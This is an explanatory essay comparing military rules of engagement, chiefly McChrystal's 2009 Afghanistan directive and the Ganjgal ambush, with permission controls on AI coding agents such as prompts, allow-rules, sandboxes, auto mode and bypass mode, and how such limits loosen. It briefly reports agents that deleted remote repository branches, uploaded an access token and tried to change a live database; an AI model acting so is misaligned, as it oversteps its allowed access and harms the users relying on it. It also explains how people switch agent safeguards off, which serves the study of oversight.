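# Overly restrictive limits and how they get loosened: rules of engagement and AI coding agents

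## What limits on force and on AI agents are, and how they can be loosened

A limit is a rule that fixes in advance what a soldier, a military unit or an AI agent may do without asking. Armies have long set limits on the use of force, and software companies now set them on AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on a person's computer. In both fields, the people who write the rules cannot foresee every situation, so a limit strict enough to prevent harm also blocks some useful actions. A ban on air strikes against houses protects families, but it also prevents a strike on a house from which gunmen are firing at a patrol. Requiring a developer to approve every command can stop an agent from wiping a database, but it also leaves the agent idle whenever the developer steps away.

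People blocked by a limit complain to whoever set it, ask for an exception, interpret it more loosely or, where they can, switch it off. Limits that hinder people too much therefore tend to loosen, sometimes by an open decision but often without one.

### Rules of engagement and tactical directives

Rules of engagement (ROE) are military orders that set when, where, against whom and how forces may use force. The Operational Law Handbook's chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020), written by US Army lawyers for legal advisers in the field, explains that the rules carry guidance from the president and the secretary of defense to deployed units, control the transition from peace to combat, and help with planning. They are based partly on the law of armed conflict but can be stricter than it. A government may rule out a lawful target or weapon because it fears escalation or worries about how the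 strike will look abroad.

The rules for any particular US mission build on the Standing Rules of Engagement, a 2005 instruction that remains partly secret. According to the copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released after a freedom-of-information request, the system is permissive by design, and commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone above them has reserved or restricted it. They adjust the rules through "supplemental measures". A commander at any level may tighten the rules and need only notify the secretary of defense, but one who finds them too restrictive has to request more authority, and any headquarters along the chain of command can refuse. Army lawyers advise the drafters of such requests that higher headquarters reasonably believe they have already provided suitable rules, and that "it is your job to explain otherwise".

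Self-defence is not subject to this procedure. Under the self-defence exception in the standing rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever limits apply to the mission. This has a strong practical justification, since rules of engagement exist partly to guide units that cannot reach higher authority, and a unit under fire has no time to try. The exception protects the unit more firmly than the individual, because a unit commander may limit how individual members defend themselves.

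The self-defence exception has no sharp boundary. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, but under the standing rules "imminent" need not mean immediate, and soldiers at any level may make the judgement. The Operational Law Handbook warns legal advisers that the line between acting in self-defence and acting to accomplish a mission is not always clear, and can shift with the level of command and the circumstances on the ground.

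A tactical directive is a commander's guidance on how to use force, issued on top of the rules of engagement. Army lawyers prefer to keep strategy and tactics out of the rules because they think prescribing tactics there only reduces flexibility, so a commander who wants to change how troops fight has to do it separately. The best-known example is General Stanley McChrystal's July 2009 directive to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. The directive restricted air strikes on homes, relied on troops to act on McChrystal's intent, and kept a self-defence exception. In principle, rules of engagement determine whether a unit has the authority to fire, and a directive guides how it uses that authority. In practice the two overlap, because a directive can also withdraw authority in particular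 conditions, as McChrystal's did.

A March 2026 Military.com article, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*, attributes many complaints about these orders to rules that are complex, change often or are poorly explained. A soldier who does not know whether he may fire can feel as constrained as one who knows he may not, and loosening the rule would not help him.

### Coding agents and their permission settings

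A coding agent works in a loop. The user describes a task, a language model chooses an action (reading a file, editing it, running a command), and the program around the model checks that action against the user's settings. If the action passes, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. According to Anthropic's guide to its permission system, the surrounding program enforces the rules, rather than the model. Written instructions affect what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows.

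The danger is mostly that agents take initiative where they shouldn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal use: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database.

The easiest way to compare the available settings is to follow one command, `npm install`, through each of them. It downloads the outside code libraries that a JavaScript project depends on. Developers run it routinely, but it is risky because a malicious package can run its own code on the machine that installs it.

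A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for a person's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read project files freely, but it must show the developer the command and ask before installing a package. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. An attentive developer might notice that a package name is misspelled, a common trick for passing off malicious code. After dozens of prompts, the same developer may no longer look. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

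An **allow-rule** is a stored setting that approves a whole class of commands in advance. The "don't ask again" option creates one. In Anthropic's example, approving the command `npm test` this way saves the pattern `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The equivalent pattern for installation, `npm install *`, would cover every package, not just the one the user was asked about. A saved command rule also applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Rules can also deny commands, and a rule that denies a command overrides any rule that allows it.

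A **sandbox** is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The operating system enforces the boundary, so it holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the project's folder and start with no access to any internet domain. The install would therefore prompt the user when it first needed the package registry's domain. After that, it could run without prompts if the user had chosen the "auto-allow" setting. A malicious package could still damage the project and, by default, read credentials stored elsewhere on the disk, but it could not send them to an unapproved domain. For this reason, Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access.

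Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a sandbox for another company's agent that offers the same choice as Claude Code's between auto-allow and regular prompting, with regular prompting as the default. Sandboxes need upkeep because each new tool may need configuring, and some tools do not work inside one at all. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude Code may offer to rerun it outside the sandbox with the user's approval.

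An **automatic check** is a model that reviews proposed actions in place of the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Routine actions, such as edits inside the project folder, skip the review. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, auto mode by default allows the installation of packages that the project's files already declare, and it blocks downloading a script from the internet and running it straight away. For a package that the project does not declare, the outcome depends on the model's assessment of the action and of what the user asked for.

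**Bypass mode** lets the agent act with few or no permission prompts. A package install runs at once, whatever the package. Rules that deny a command still apply, and the agent still asks before deleting something like the user's whole home folder. Recent versions let users turn off that prompt too, with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

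The number of prompts these settings produce is a poor measure of how restrictive they are. Claude Code also has a "don't ask" mode that shows no prompts and refuses whatever the user has not approved in advance, which makes it one of the tightest settings. The sandbox can be combined with the other settings because it limits what a command can reach once it runs, while the modes determine whether it runs. An agent in bypass mode inside a sealed container may well be safer than an agent in Manual mode on a laptop that holds the passwords to a live database, if the person at the laptop has stopped reading the prompts.

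### Formal revision and informal widening

Limits loosen either through formal revision, when someone with the authority to change them does so openly, or through informal widening, when they come to permit more in practice while their text or official purpose stays the same.

When General David Petraeus took command in Afghanistan in July 2010, he formally revised the limits on force. According to a 2016 account by Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, a former officer, which the ICRC reprints, he found the existing directives generally sound. He also found that commanders below him had been adding their own restrictions, and he barred them from doing so. This is his own description of his decision, but it suggests that troops faced tighter limits than their top commander had signed, and that limits can become stricter in practice as well as looser.

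Rules of engagement are usually loosened informally through the self-defence exception. Suppose a headquarters needs a general's approval to strike a building, except in self-defence. An officer watching a drone feed sees armed men some distance from friendly troops, classes them as an imminent threat and orders the strike without asking the general. He may be right, and the exception exists for such cases. But if officers routinely do this, the exception becomes the normal way to get a strike approved, even though the written rules have not changed.

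Anthropic formally revised its own limit in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for paying individuals and teams. It defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, citing its own tests. According to Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, the change took effect on 14 August. Later versions extend the default to every plan. Users had been informally widening the old limit well before that. Anthropic observed that many had set blanket allow-rules for convenience while staying in manual-approval mode. Under their settings, a person was still supposed to review the agent's commands, but nobody reviewed the ones that could do the most damage. Approval fatigue goes further, because it loosens the limit in practice without any change to the settings.

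The line between revising a limit and informally widening it is less clear for software than for armies. A developer may save an allow-rule on her own machine, and the settings file records it, so in one sense she has revised her own limit. It still counts as informal widening because the mode is officially meant to ensure human review of risky actions, and that review has stopped. The case is clearer on a company machine, where the employer set the limit. The employer can also lock some settings, including whether bypass mode is available.

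Informal widening of limits is harder to study than formal revision. A formal revision has a text, a date and a person responsible for it, so an analyst can compare what happened before and after. Researchers have to reconstruct informal widening from strike logs, usage records, testimony or the harm that follows, and they will often miss when it began.

### Where the two cases differ

Restraint can put soldiers' lives at risk, while developers mostly lose time. When Petraeus acted, there was substantial concern that efforts to spare civilians were unduly limiting the protection of his troops. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch post, objects to permission prompts because they prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. A soldier who stretches a rule may be saving a friend's life, and that reason deserves a hearing even when stretching the rule is wrong. A developer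 who switches off a prompt seldom has a comparable reason. A coding agent also doesn't ordinarily need a self-defence exception, since it can nearly always wait for an answer, even if that takes hours.

Limits can loosen just as quickly when the motives for loosening them are weaker. Widening a military limit generally requires other people to cooperate, such as an officer who approves the strike or a lawyer who accepts the reasoning, while a developer can widen an AI agent's limits alone with one keystroke.

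A directive is prone to reinterpretation because it depends on the judgement of thousands of people, who have to understand it, remember it and apply it under stress. This is why the Operational Law Handbook stresses training and treats the pocket card that summarises the rules as no substitute for knowing them. A permission prompt stops the program until someone answers, but people may answer without reading it, or a stored rule may keep it from appearing. Automatic checks are more like directives, because a model has to judge whether a user's vague request covers a particular action, much as an officer has to judge whether a threat is imminent.

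Because of these differences, military experience cannot show how often developers will abandon a limit, or that they would be justified in doing so. It can suggest where to look for loosening in software, for instance in exceptions and in rules added or dropped by people at lower levels than the policy's author.

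## Why people loosen limits that cost them too much

People who loosen a limit are seldom reckless. Following the limit takes time, effort or risk now, while the protection may come later or go to someone else, and they decide that the protection isn't worth it. Sometimes they are right, and a short calculation for permission prompts shows when.

### The cost of reading a prompt

Careful reading pays only when the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the time it takes. Let q be the share of prompts that are harmful, d the chance that reading catches a harmful one, L the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and c the cost of reading one prompt. A user gains from reading a prompt only if

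q × d × L > c

In an invented example, a developer needs 30 seconds to read a prompt properly and her time is worth $100 an hour, so c is about 83 cents. One prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and she would notice the problem 80% of the time if she read it. Reading breaks even if a harmful prompt would cause a loss of about $10,400, which is 83 cents divided by (0.0001 × 0.8). At 60 prompts a day, she would meet one harmful prompt in roughly eight months of work, after spending about $8,300 worth of time on reading. She loses by reading if the worst her agent can do is spoil an afternoon's work, but gains if it can wipe a customer database.

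She can also glance at each prompt. Suppose a three-second glance costs 8 cents and catches one harmful prompt in five. Glancing breaks even when a harmful prompt would cause a loss of about $4,200, and a full reading is worth the extra time only when the loss exceeds $12,500. Between those figures, glancing is her best policy, although a colleague watching her would think she had stopped paying attention.

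Reading prompts becomes harder to justify as agents improve. If the agent becomes ten times safer, so that one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, the loss at which reading breaks even rises to about $104,000. Many users will then sensibly stop reading, which cancels some of the gain in safety. Suppose $50,000 is at stake. With the original agent, the developer reads the prompts, misses one harmful prompt in five, and faces an expected loss of $1 per prompt. With an agent five times safer, reading is no longer worth her time, so she approves everything. Her expected loss is still $1 per prompt, though she saves the reading time. With an agent ten times safer, her expected loss halves, but it would have fallen by nine-tenths if she had kept reading.

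A user who bears only a tenth of the loss behaves like one whose agent is ten times safer. Reading the prompt is worthwhile for her only if the total damage would reach about $104,000, but the people who bear the rest, such as her employer or the customers whose records disappear, would want her to read it from $10,400 upwards. Between those two figures, skipping the prompt is reasonable for her but a bad choice for the group as a whole.

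*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applied nearly the same inequality to security advice for ordinary internet users. Herley argued that advice does more harm than good, and that users will ignore it, unless the burden of following it is less than the harm of an attack multiplied by the reduction in its likelihood. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice against it must take less than a second a day to follow, or it wastes more time than the attack does. He also put US phishing losses at no more than $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. Banks generally refunded stolen money, so customers bore little of that loss.

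Herley's dollar figures are old, but the inequality does not depend on them. A more serious weakness is that he inferred users' reasoning from national totals, without observing anyone weigh the trade-off. He also conceded that nobody knew how many accounts attackers broke into because of weak passwords. Users did not know either, so they were guessing when they refused, and the guess happened to save them effort.

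Counting only the harms that a check catches can also undervalue it. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty security certificates had ever saved a user, but he observed that criminals preferred running their sites without certificates to risking a warning. The warnings therefore had some effect even if they never saved anyone directly. Prompts from coding agents may have a similar effect. If attackers know that nobody reads the prompts, they have less reason to disguise a malicious command, and q may rise.

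A user also never sees q directly. She judges it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, about 90% of users will meet no harmful prompt in their first 1,000. If the rate is one in 1,000, 37% will still have a clean record, which will look the same as the clean records of users with the safer agent.

### A unit under fire

Soldiers face a harsher version of the same problem. When a unit holds its fire, its own members are immediately at greater risk. The benefit comes later and is shared by the whole force, if commanders are right that killing civilians drives their relatives and neighbours to side with the insurgents.

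Another invented example shows how wide the gap can be. A platoon of 30 soldiers belongs to a force of 60,000. Holding fire on one occasion adds 0.01 expected casualties to the platoon but prevents 0.05 across the force over the following months, five times as many. If that benefit spreads evenly, the platoon's share is one part in 2,000, which is 400 times smaller than the risk it took on.

The result changes if the platoon that holds fire gets much of the benefit. If half of the later attacks that restraint prevents would have been on that platoon, it gains 0.025 and loses 0.01, so holding fire is in its own interest. A unit that expects to patrol the same valley for a year therefore has more reason to hold fire than one passing through. This is a deduction from the arithmetic, and evidence could overturn it.

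A general and a platoon leader can therefore disagree about the same rule without either misjudging the facts. The general sees the gain to the whole force but is not under fire. The platoon leader sees casualties among his own soldiers and may never learn of the later attacks the rule prevented. The civilians in the house gain most from the restraint, but neither officer counts them when weighing the rule's benefits and harms unless someone adds them.

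### Duty, law and blame

Many people do consider others when deciding whether to follow a rule. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company about its security rules. Forty-seven described situations in which following the rules slowed their work. Thirteen mentioned colleagues using each other's logins because new accounts took so long to arrive, and one described a newcomer who got his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. But 108 of the 118 said they took active steps to protect the company's information. When they broke a rule, they often tried to achieve its purpose in another way, for example by writing down passwords and then protecting the paper.

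The interviews are some evidence that people who dropped the rule still cared about its purpose, which a pure cost calculation would not predict. But the employees came from one company, volunteered after its chief information security officer encouraged them to take part, and described their own behaviour, so they may have been more conscientious than their colleagues or wished to seem so. Good intentions also did not make their substitutes for the rule safe. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them, which the researchers cite as an example of false security.

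The review-cost model can describe the temptation to break a legal limit, but it can't help decide whether that limit should be loosened. A unit may never shoot its prisoners, however great the burden of guarding them. The model applies better to limits that a commander has made stricter than the law requires, since he chose those partly by weighing their drawbacks and may weigh them again.

A developer who would lose her job over a deleted database has more at stake than her share of the financial loss. Fear of blame gives her a reason to read the approval prompts, but it may also give her a reason merely to look careful. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pointed out that workers never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can protest by working to rule. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by doing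 what everybody did. Staff who expect this have an incentive to leave a tidy record, and a log of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone read the prompts.

### Four accounts of drift

The calculation treats each prompt as a separate decision by one person. Older research on accidents and office security covers what happens among many people over months, when no one decides to abandon the rule.

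Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and in doing so they discover which methods take less effort. Managers meanwhile press for lower costs. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, and Rasmussen expected it to migrate there systematically. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while the campaigns last.

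Unlike the review-cost model alone, Rasmussen's account predicts that when several defences guard against the same accident, they will decay together under steady cost pressure. Breaking one has no visible effect, so nobody notices or corrects it. His example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, where people in separate parts of the operation had each economised without seeing what the others had done. The same could happen on a software team if a developer stopped reading prompts because the sandbox would contain any damage, while an administrator relaxed the sandbox because developers reviewed every command.

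Rasmussen also thought that workers who gain a wider safety margin tend to adapt until they are operating near the edge again, and that excessive margins are likely to erode unpredictably under pressure. The developer who stops reading once her agent becomes safer is a small example of this adaptation.

Rasmussen drew his account largely from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. This may make drift look more dangerous than it is, because courts do not report on workplaces that drifted without harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces drift in a variety of scenarios. The simulation confirms that the forces Rasmussen named are enough to produce drift, but it cannot establish how strong they are in a real firm.

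*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the loss of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, which the design did not allow for. After each flight, engineers at NASA and its contractor examined the damage, found a reason to think a safety margin remained, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Once one damaged seal had passed, the next looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures. Unlike Rasmussen's workers, who slide away from the rules to save effort, the engineers loosened the standard through the official review itself. If she is right, adding another review will not necessarily stop the loosening, because the new reviewers will start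 from the same precedents.

Snook (2000) attributed a different kind of failure to what he called practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. A radar plane was controlling both flights. The written orders required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters regularly went in first. This did no harm until fighter pilots who relied on the written orders met helicopters they didn't expect.

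Snook argues that each group's shortcut may work well for years within the group, but becomes dangerous in the rare moment when one group assumes that the others still follow the written rules. Neither Rasmussen's pressure towards the boundary nor Vaughan's chain of precedents singles out that moment. Snook's account also implies that a lack of harm inside one unit is weak evidence that its habits are safe. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, treats the shootdown as a lesson about rules of engagement when services operate together. She begins with the Air Force secretary's 1993 assurance that briefings before each mission were enough preparation for flights of this kind.

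For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that each person has a limited tolerance for the demands of security, which a company should manage like any other budget. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the burden accumulates over tasks, and that how heavy it feels to people matters more than any measurement of it. Her examples include half an hour a day spent logging in.

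The compliance budget implies that a rule can fail because of other rules. A developer who has used up her patience on passwords, expense forms and mandatory training may approve her agent's commands unread, even though the prompts are no more burdensome than last month. The three other accounts give no particular reason to expect this. The budget idea also suggests that removing an unrelated nuisance could improve attention to prompts, which a company could test. Seventeen interviews can support the idea of a budget but cannot measure its size. *Human factors* (2009), a journalist's summary of the research, notes that the effect of the same burden varies between people and over time.

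### How caution stacks

Soldiers and employees usually face more than one limit. Suppose a commander's orders permit 100 kinds of action, and each of three levels of command below him removes 20% of the actions that reach it. The first level leaves 80, the second 64, and the third about 51, so the troops lose nearly half of what the orders permit. A fourth level would leave about 41.

The number of actions left depends on how much the bans overlap. If all three levels ban the same 20 of the original 100 actions, 80 remain, but if each level bans a different 20, only 40 remain. Real restrictions probably fall somewhere in between, since officers worry about similar things but do not coordinate.

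Officers have a reason to add such margins. A colonel may lose his command if his troops kill civilians, but if a patrol holds back and gets hurt, the injuries may never appear in a report that names him. He gets most of the benefit of caution, while the platoon bears most of the harm. Software companies can end up in the same position when a security department, a project lead and a developer each add rules that deny commands, and the denials accumulate.

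If three headquarters must all approve a request to relax a rule, and each approves 80% of the requests it sees, about half get through. A unit that learns how often requests are refused may stop making them.

Stacked restrictions also weaken a formal revision from the top. If a commander finds that his troops may take only 51 of the 100 actions he meant to allow, persuading one of the three levels to withdraw its cuts raises the number to 64. Any loosening of his own rules would still be subject to all three levels' cuts. This may be why Petraeus barred his subordinates in Afghanistan from adding restrictions.

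The people at the bottom feel the combined burden of every layer as if it came from a single rule. They have the strongest reason to loosen that rule informally, and the people who set each layer have the least reason to expect it, because they see only the small restriction they added.

### Routes of informal widening

People who cannot change a limit's text can still change what it permits in several ways. The least visible is reflex approval, in which a person approves every request without examining it, as web users did when repeated false alarms led them to click through certificate warnings. Logs record careless and careful approvals identically, except perhaps for how quickly the person responded. Anthropic reports that its users approve the great majority of the prompts they see, but a high approval rate alone does not prove inattention, because most commands are harmless.

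Someone who stretches an exception relabels an ordinary case so that the rule no longer applies to it. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, an employee learned from co-workers to have outside contacts change a document's file type so that it would get past the company's filters. Officers can likewise relabel a case as self-defence. Stretching an exception leaves a record, but every case in it appears to comply, so an investigator has to compare the labels with the facts.

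Broad standing grants, such as a developer's allow-rules, replace many decisions with one, and they can be sound. If 5% of commands carry 90% of the danger, then under the invented figures above, reading those few prompts is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about $580, while reading the rest is worthwhile only above $99,000. A rule that approves the rest in advance therefore costs the developer little. Problems arise when patterns are wide enough to cover both kinds of command, or when grants remain after they are no longer needed. Nineteen of the 118 employees complained that their company managed access badly, and one said that five or six people who had left the business or changed jobs within it still had a password.

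Approval can also move down the hierarchy. When a rule reserves a decision for a senior person who is busy, a deputy may start making it, and then the deputy's assistant. Often nobody openly orders the change, and nobody notices that the decision is no longer made by someone with an overview, which was the rule's official purpose. Twenty-nine employees told Kirlappos and colleagues that their managers controlled access to data, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Those managers were also responsible for their teams' output, so when they granted an exception, they shared the applicant's wish to get on with the work.

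The most direct way to loosen a limit is to switch it off. Sasse lists office workers who used toy dipping birds and mouse-jigglers, devices that simulate mouse movement, to stop their screens from locking automatically. The screen lock was still in company policy and on every computer, but it no longer had any effect. Bypass mode similarly turns off a coding agent's prompts, and no device is needed. Because developers enable this mode with a setting or launch command, a company can detect it more easily than it can detect a developer who has stopped reading the prompts.

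## The 2009 Afghanistan directive and the troops' complaints

General McChrystal's tactical directive of July 2009 came under many of these pressures. Soldiers complained that it put them at greater risk, officers between them and the general added caution of their own, and thirteen months later a new commander revised it. The directive's public wording, a Senate hearing and reports by journalists in the field document this fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence of how many soldiers died because of the directive.

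### Why McChrystal issued it

International military operations reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, 39% of the civilians who died in the war that year, according to an article by Petraeus and Kolenda that the ICRC reprints. The Taliban used the deaths for propaganda and recruitment, and by 2009 Afghans were reportedly losing faith in their government and the foreign forces.

The figure of 828 probably includes people killed by Afghan government forces. A June 2010 Associated Press report, published by CBS News as *Soldiers Decry Military's Use of Force Rules*, cites the United Nations for the same 39% but attributes it to international and Afghan government forces together. It also puts the 2009 total at 2,412 or more, up 14%. That implies about 2,116 deaths in 2008, 39% of which is about 825, so both accounts seem to use the same count. If the AP's attribution is right, foreign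 forces alone killed fewer than 828.

The problem became urgent in May 2009, when US aircraft bombed the village of Garani in Farah province during a long firefight. The bombing killed at least 26 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009). In June, US Central Command, the regional headquarters above McChrystal's, concluded that the strikes had been lawful, but it recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first whenever troops faced no direct or imminent threat. McChrystal, who had taken command on 15 June, issued his directive on 2 July. He set a limit stricter than the law because obeying the law had not prevented deaths that the generals thought were losing them the war.

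### What the directive restricted

The directive's central clause authorised air strikes and indirect fire (artillery and mortars) against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions", which stayed classified. A looser instruction covered other places where civilians were likely to die. There, leaders at all levels had to scrutinise and limit the use of force, and weigh what a strike would gain against the long-term harm of civilian deaths. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), an official news report, explained that if Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, the NATO force could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for aircraft.

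The directive also reserved entry into Afghan houses for Afghan forces, and barred foreign troops from entering or firing on mosques and other religious or historical sites except in self-defence.

A note added that nothing in the directive prevented commanders from protecting their troops' lives in self-defence "where it is determined no other options" would effectively counter the threat. The list of options stayed classified too. On its face, the note's exception is narrower than the self-defence exception in the US standing rules, which has no general requirement that a unit try everything else first. Withdrawing is another option, so under McChrystal's note a patrol leader had to decide, under fire, whether he could safely leave. Many of the later complaints concern that judgement.

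McChrystal relied on his intent to cover what the clauses did not. He wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation on a complex battlefield, and that he expected the whole force, "down to the most junior soldiers", to understand his purpose and act on it. This approach can cover cases that no rule foresees, but it leaves each officer to work out how much caution the general wants.

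McChrystal admitted that restraint endangered his troops but argued that excessive force would endanger them more. He thought the coalition could defeat itself by alienating the population, even though the Taliban could not defeat it militarily. According to RFE/RL, he believed each civilian death could turn the victim's family against NATO and towards the Taliban. When a frustrated soldier challenged him, he answered that the Russians had killed a million Afghans "and that didn't work".

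Celeste Ward Gventer, a defence analyst, criticised the theory behind this in RAND's *Why U.S. Soldiers in Afghanistan Are So Frustrated* (2010). She asked how much of the population the coalition had to win over, how anyone would measure it, and how winning people over would lead to success. She also wrote that restraint might backfire if Afghans took it for weakness. These objections are strong against the claim that sparing civilians would win the war, but weaker against the argument that it would save soldiers' lives. That argument requires only that killing civilians leads to more attacks, whether or not Afghans come to trust foreign troops. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US forces, mentioned some evidence for this in August 2010. A study released by the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, had found that a typical incident that killed two civilians provoked six revenge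 attacks in the same district.

### Complaints from the field

In February 2010 a young Marine lieutenant crouching in a poppy field in Marjah, in southern Afghanistan, radioed for an air strike on a compound. He believed that a sniper inside was firing at his men. The request was refused because civilians might be in the compound and the Marines had not seen the muzzle flash that would have confirmed where the gunman was. An AP journalist witnessed the refusal but did not report whether anyone in the unit was hurt afterwards, or who was in the compound. Given those doubts about the target, this looks like the kind of strike that McChrystal meant to stop, and he had accepted that stopping such strikes would frustrate troops like the lieutenant.

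Another scene from Marjah shows how easily troops could blame the directive for limits set by other rules. Marines came upon three men beside a motorcycle and suspected they were Taliban who would fight them later. The men were unarmed, so the squad leader concluded that the rules required him to let them go. The public text of McChrystal's directive does not address that situation, and the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on people who are not fighters.

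In early June 2010 a small Army convoy drove into a night ambush on the edge of Kandahar city. Pulitzer Center's *Will Petraeus Change the Rules for Shooting Back?* (2010) describes how shrapnel hit a turret gunner, Private First Class Trevor Longcore, within seconds. His comrades saw muzzle flashes but thought they had to identify the man pulling the trigger before they could shoot back. They waited under fire until an officer radioed his permission, and the delay let the attackers escape. The directive's public text did not require the soldiers to wait. Colonel Wayne Sparks, a coalition spokesman, called the problem largely one of "perception". He said NATO's rules of engagement had not changed, but the directives had influenced how troops read them.

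Marines in Marjah told the same reporter that they could not shoot until someone shot at them, even when they saw an attack taking shape. Insurgents who knew this fired from a distance, then dropped their weapons and walked away. The US standing rules allow force against demonstrated hostile intent, so these Marines were under a stricter rule or believed they were. But one Marine platoon leader, Staff Sergeant Christopher Whitman, argued that discipline was the only way to avoid the big mistakes that lose local support.

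The most troubling claim is that the limit made some soldiers take more risk. Gventer cites a *New York Times* report that some troops deliberately exposed their position and drew enemy fire, because being under fire got them approval for air support. These troops created a real case of self-defence instead of relabelling an ordinary one. Gventer reports this second-hand and doesn't say how many units did it, but a rule that permits strikes mainly for units in danger clearly gives units that want a strike a reason to put themselves in danger.

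### The battle of Ganjgal

The ambush at Ganjgal, a village in Kunar province near the Pakistani border, seemed to prove the troops right. On 8 September 2009, about 90 Afghan soldiers and border police, with about a dozen US trainers, set out to search the village and meet its elders, who had publicly disavowed the Taliban. Just after dawn, insurgents opened fire from the houses and the surrounding slopes. Five Americans, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died, one of the Americans a month later of his wounds.

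McClatchy newspapers reporter Jonathan Landay was with the trainers. According to his eyewitness account, quoted in PJ Media's *Recent Afghanistan news stories* (2009), US commanders rejected repeated calls for artillery, citing new rules on civilian casualties. The trainers had expected air cover within five minutes, but helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Landay also saw women and children in the village bringing the insurgents ammunition. The next day, the Long War Journal's *4 Marines, 9 Afghan troops killed in Kunar ambush* (2009) predicted further questions about restrictive rules of engagement.

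The Army and Marine colonels who investigated the battle reached a different conclusion. McClatchy obtained their summary and reported it in an article that Truthout reposted as *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*. The commander of the base that controlled the operation was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. Two majors, the senior officers present, kept leaving the operations centre, and a captain who had already worked the night shift ran it for more than four hours after the fighting began. Artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and nobody authorised another between 6:39 a.m. and 4:15 p.m.

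One of the majors told the investigators that he had refused further artillery because he did not know where the friendly troops were, the target was close to the village, and the requests were garbled or incomplete. The investigators did not think that confusion on the radio explained a whole day without artillery. They also rejected the belief of officers in the battle that McChrystal's directive was to blame. *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) reports that a fire support sergeant and an air controller both tried to help early in the fight, but higher echelons overruled them. Their job was to arrange such support under the same directive, and they evidently thought they could provide it.

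Air support failed for reasons unrelated to civilians. A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer refused to divert it because the request had not come through his brigade headquarters and the aircraft had another task. The investigators thought it highly probable that three Marines and a Navy medic died during the hour or more it took to get proper authorisation. They judged the refusal technically correct but its consequences devastating. The official announcement, Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), was milder, attributing the delay to the severity of the situation and to planning for fire and air support that had left out the appropriate people.

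The investigation's case for clearing the directive is stronger on its text than on its influence. McChrystal's note on self-defence covered troops pinned down in a valley with no way out, so the wording did not require a refusal. But a major who worries about a nearby village may be thinking of the directive even when it does not apply, and Landay reported that commanders invoked the new rules at the time. Officers who had lost track of the battle may have found it easier to refuse because of what they believed about the directive. Loosening the rule would not have corrected that belief unless they had also understood the change, and the majors would still have been away from the operations centre.

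### What the complaints can establish

The evidence does not show that the directive caused a death in any of these named cases, but they are a poor basis for concluding that it never did. The cases are few, they became public because a reporter was present or a soldier was angry, and the reporters were mostly where the fighting was heaviest. Soldiers' accounts also usually omit any family that survived because headquarters refused a strike, since a soldier remembers the refusal but seldom learns who was in the house.

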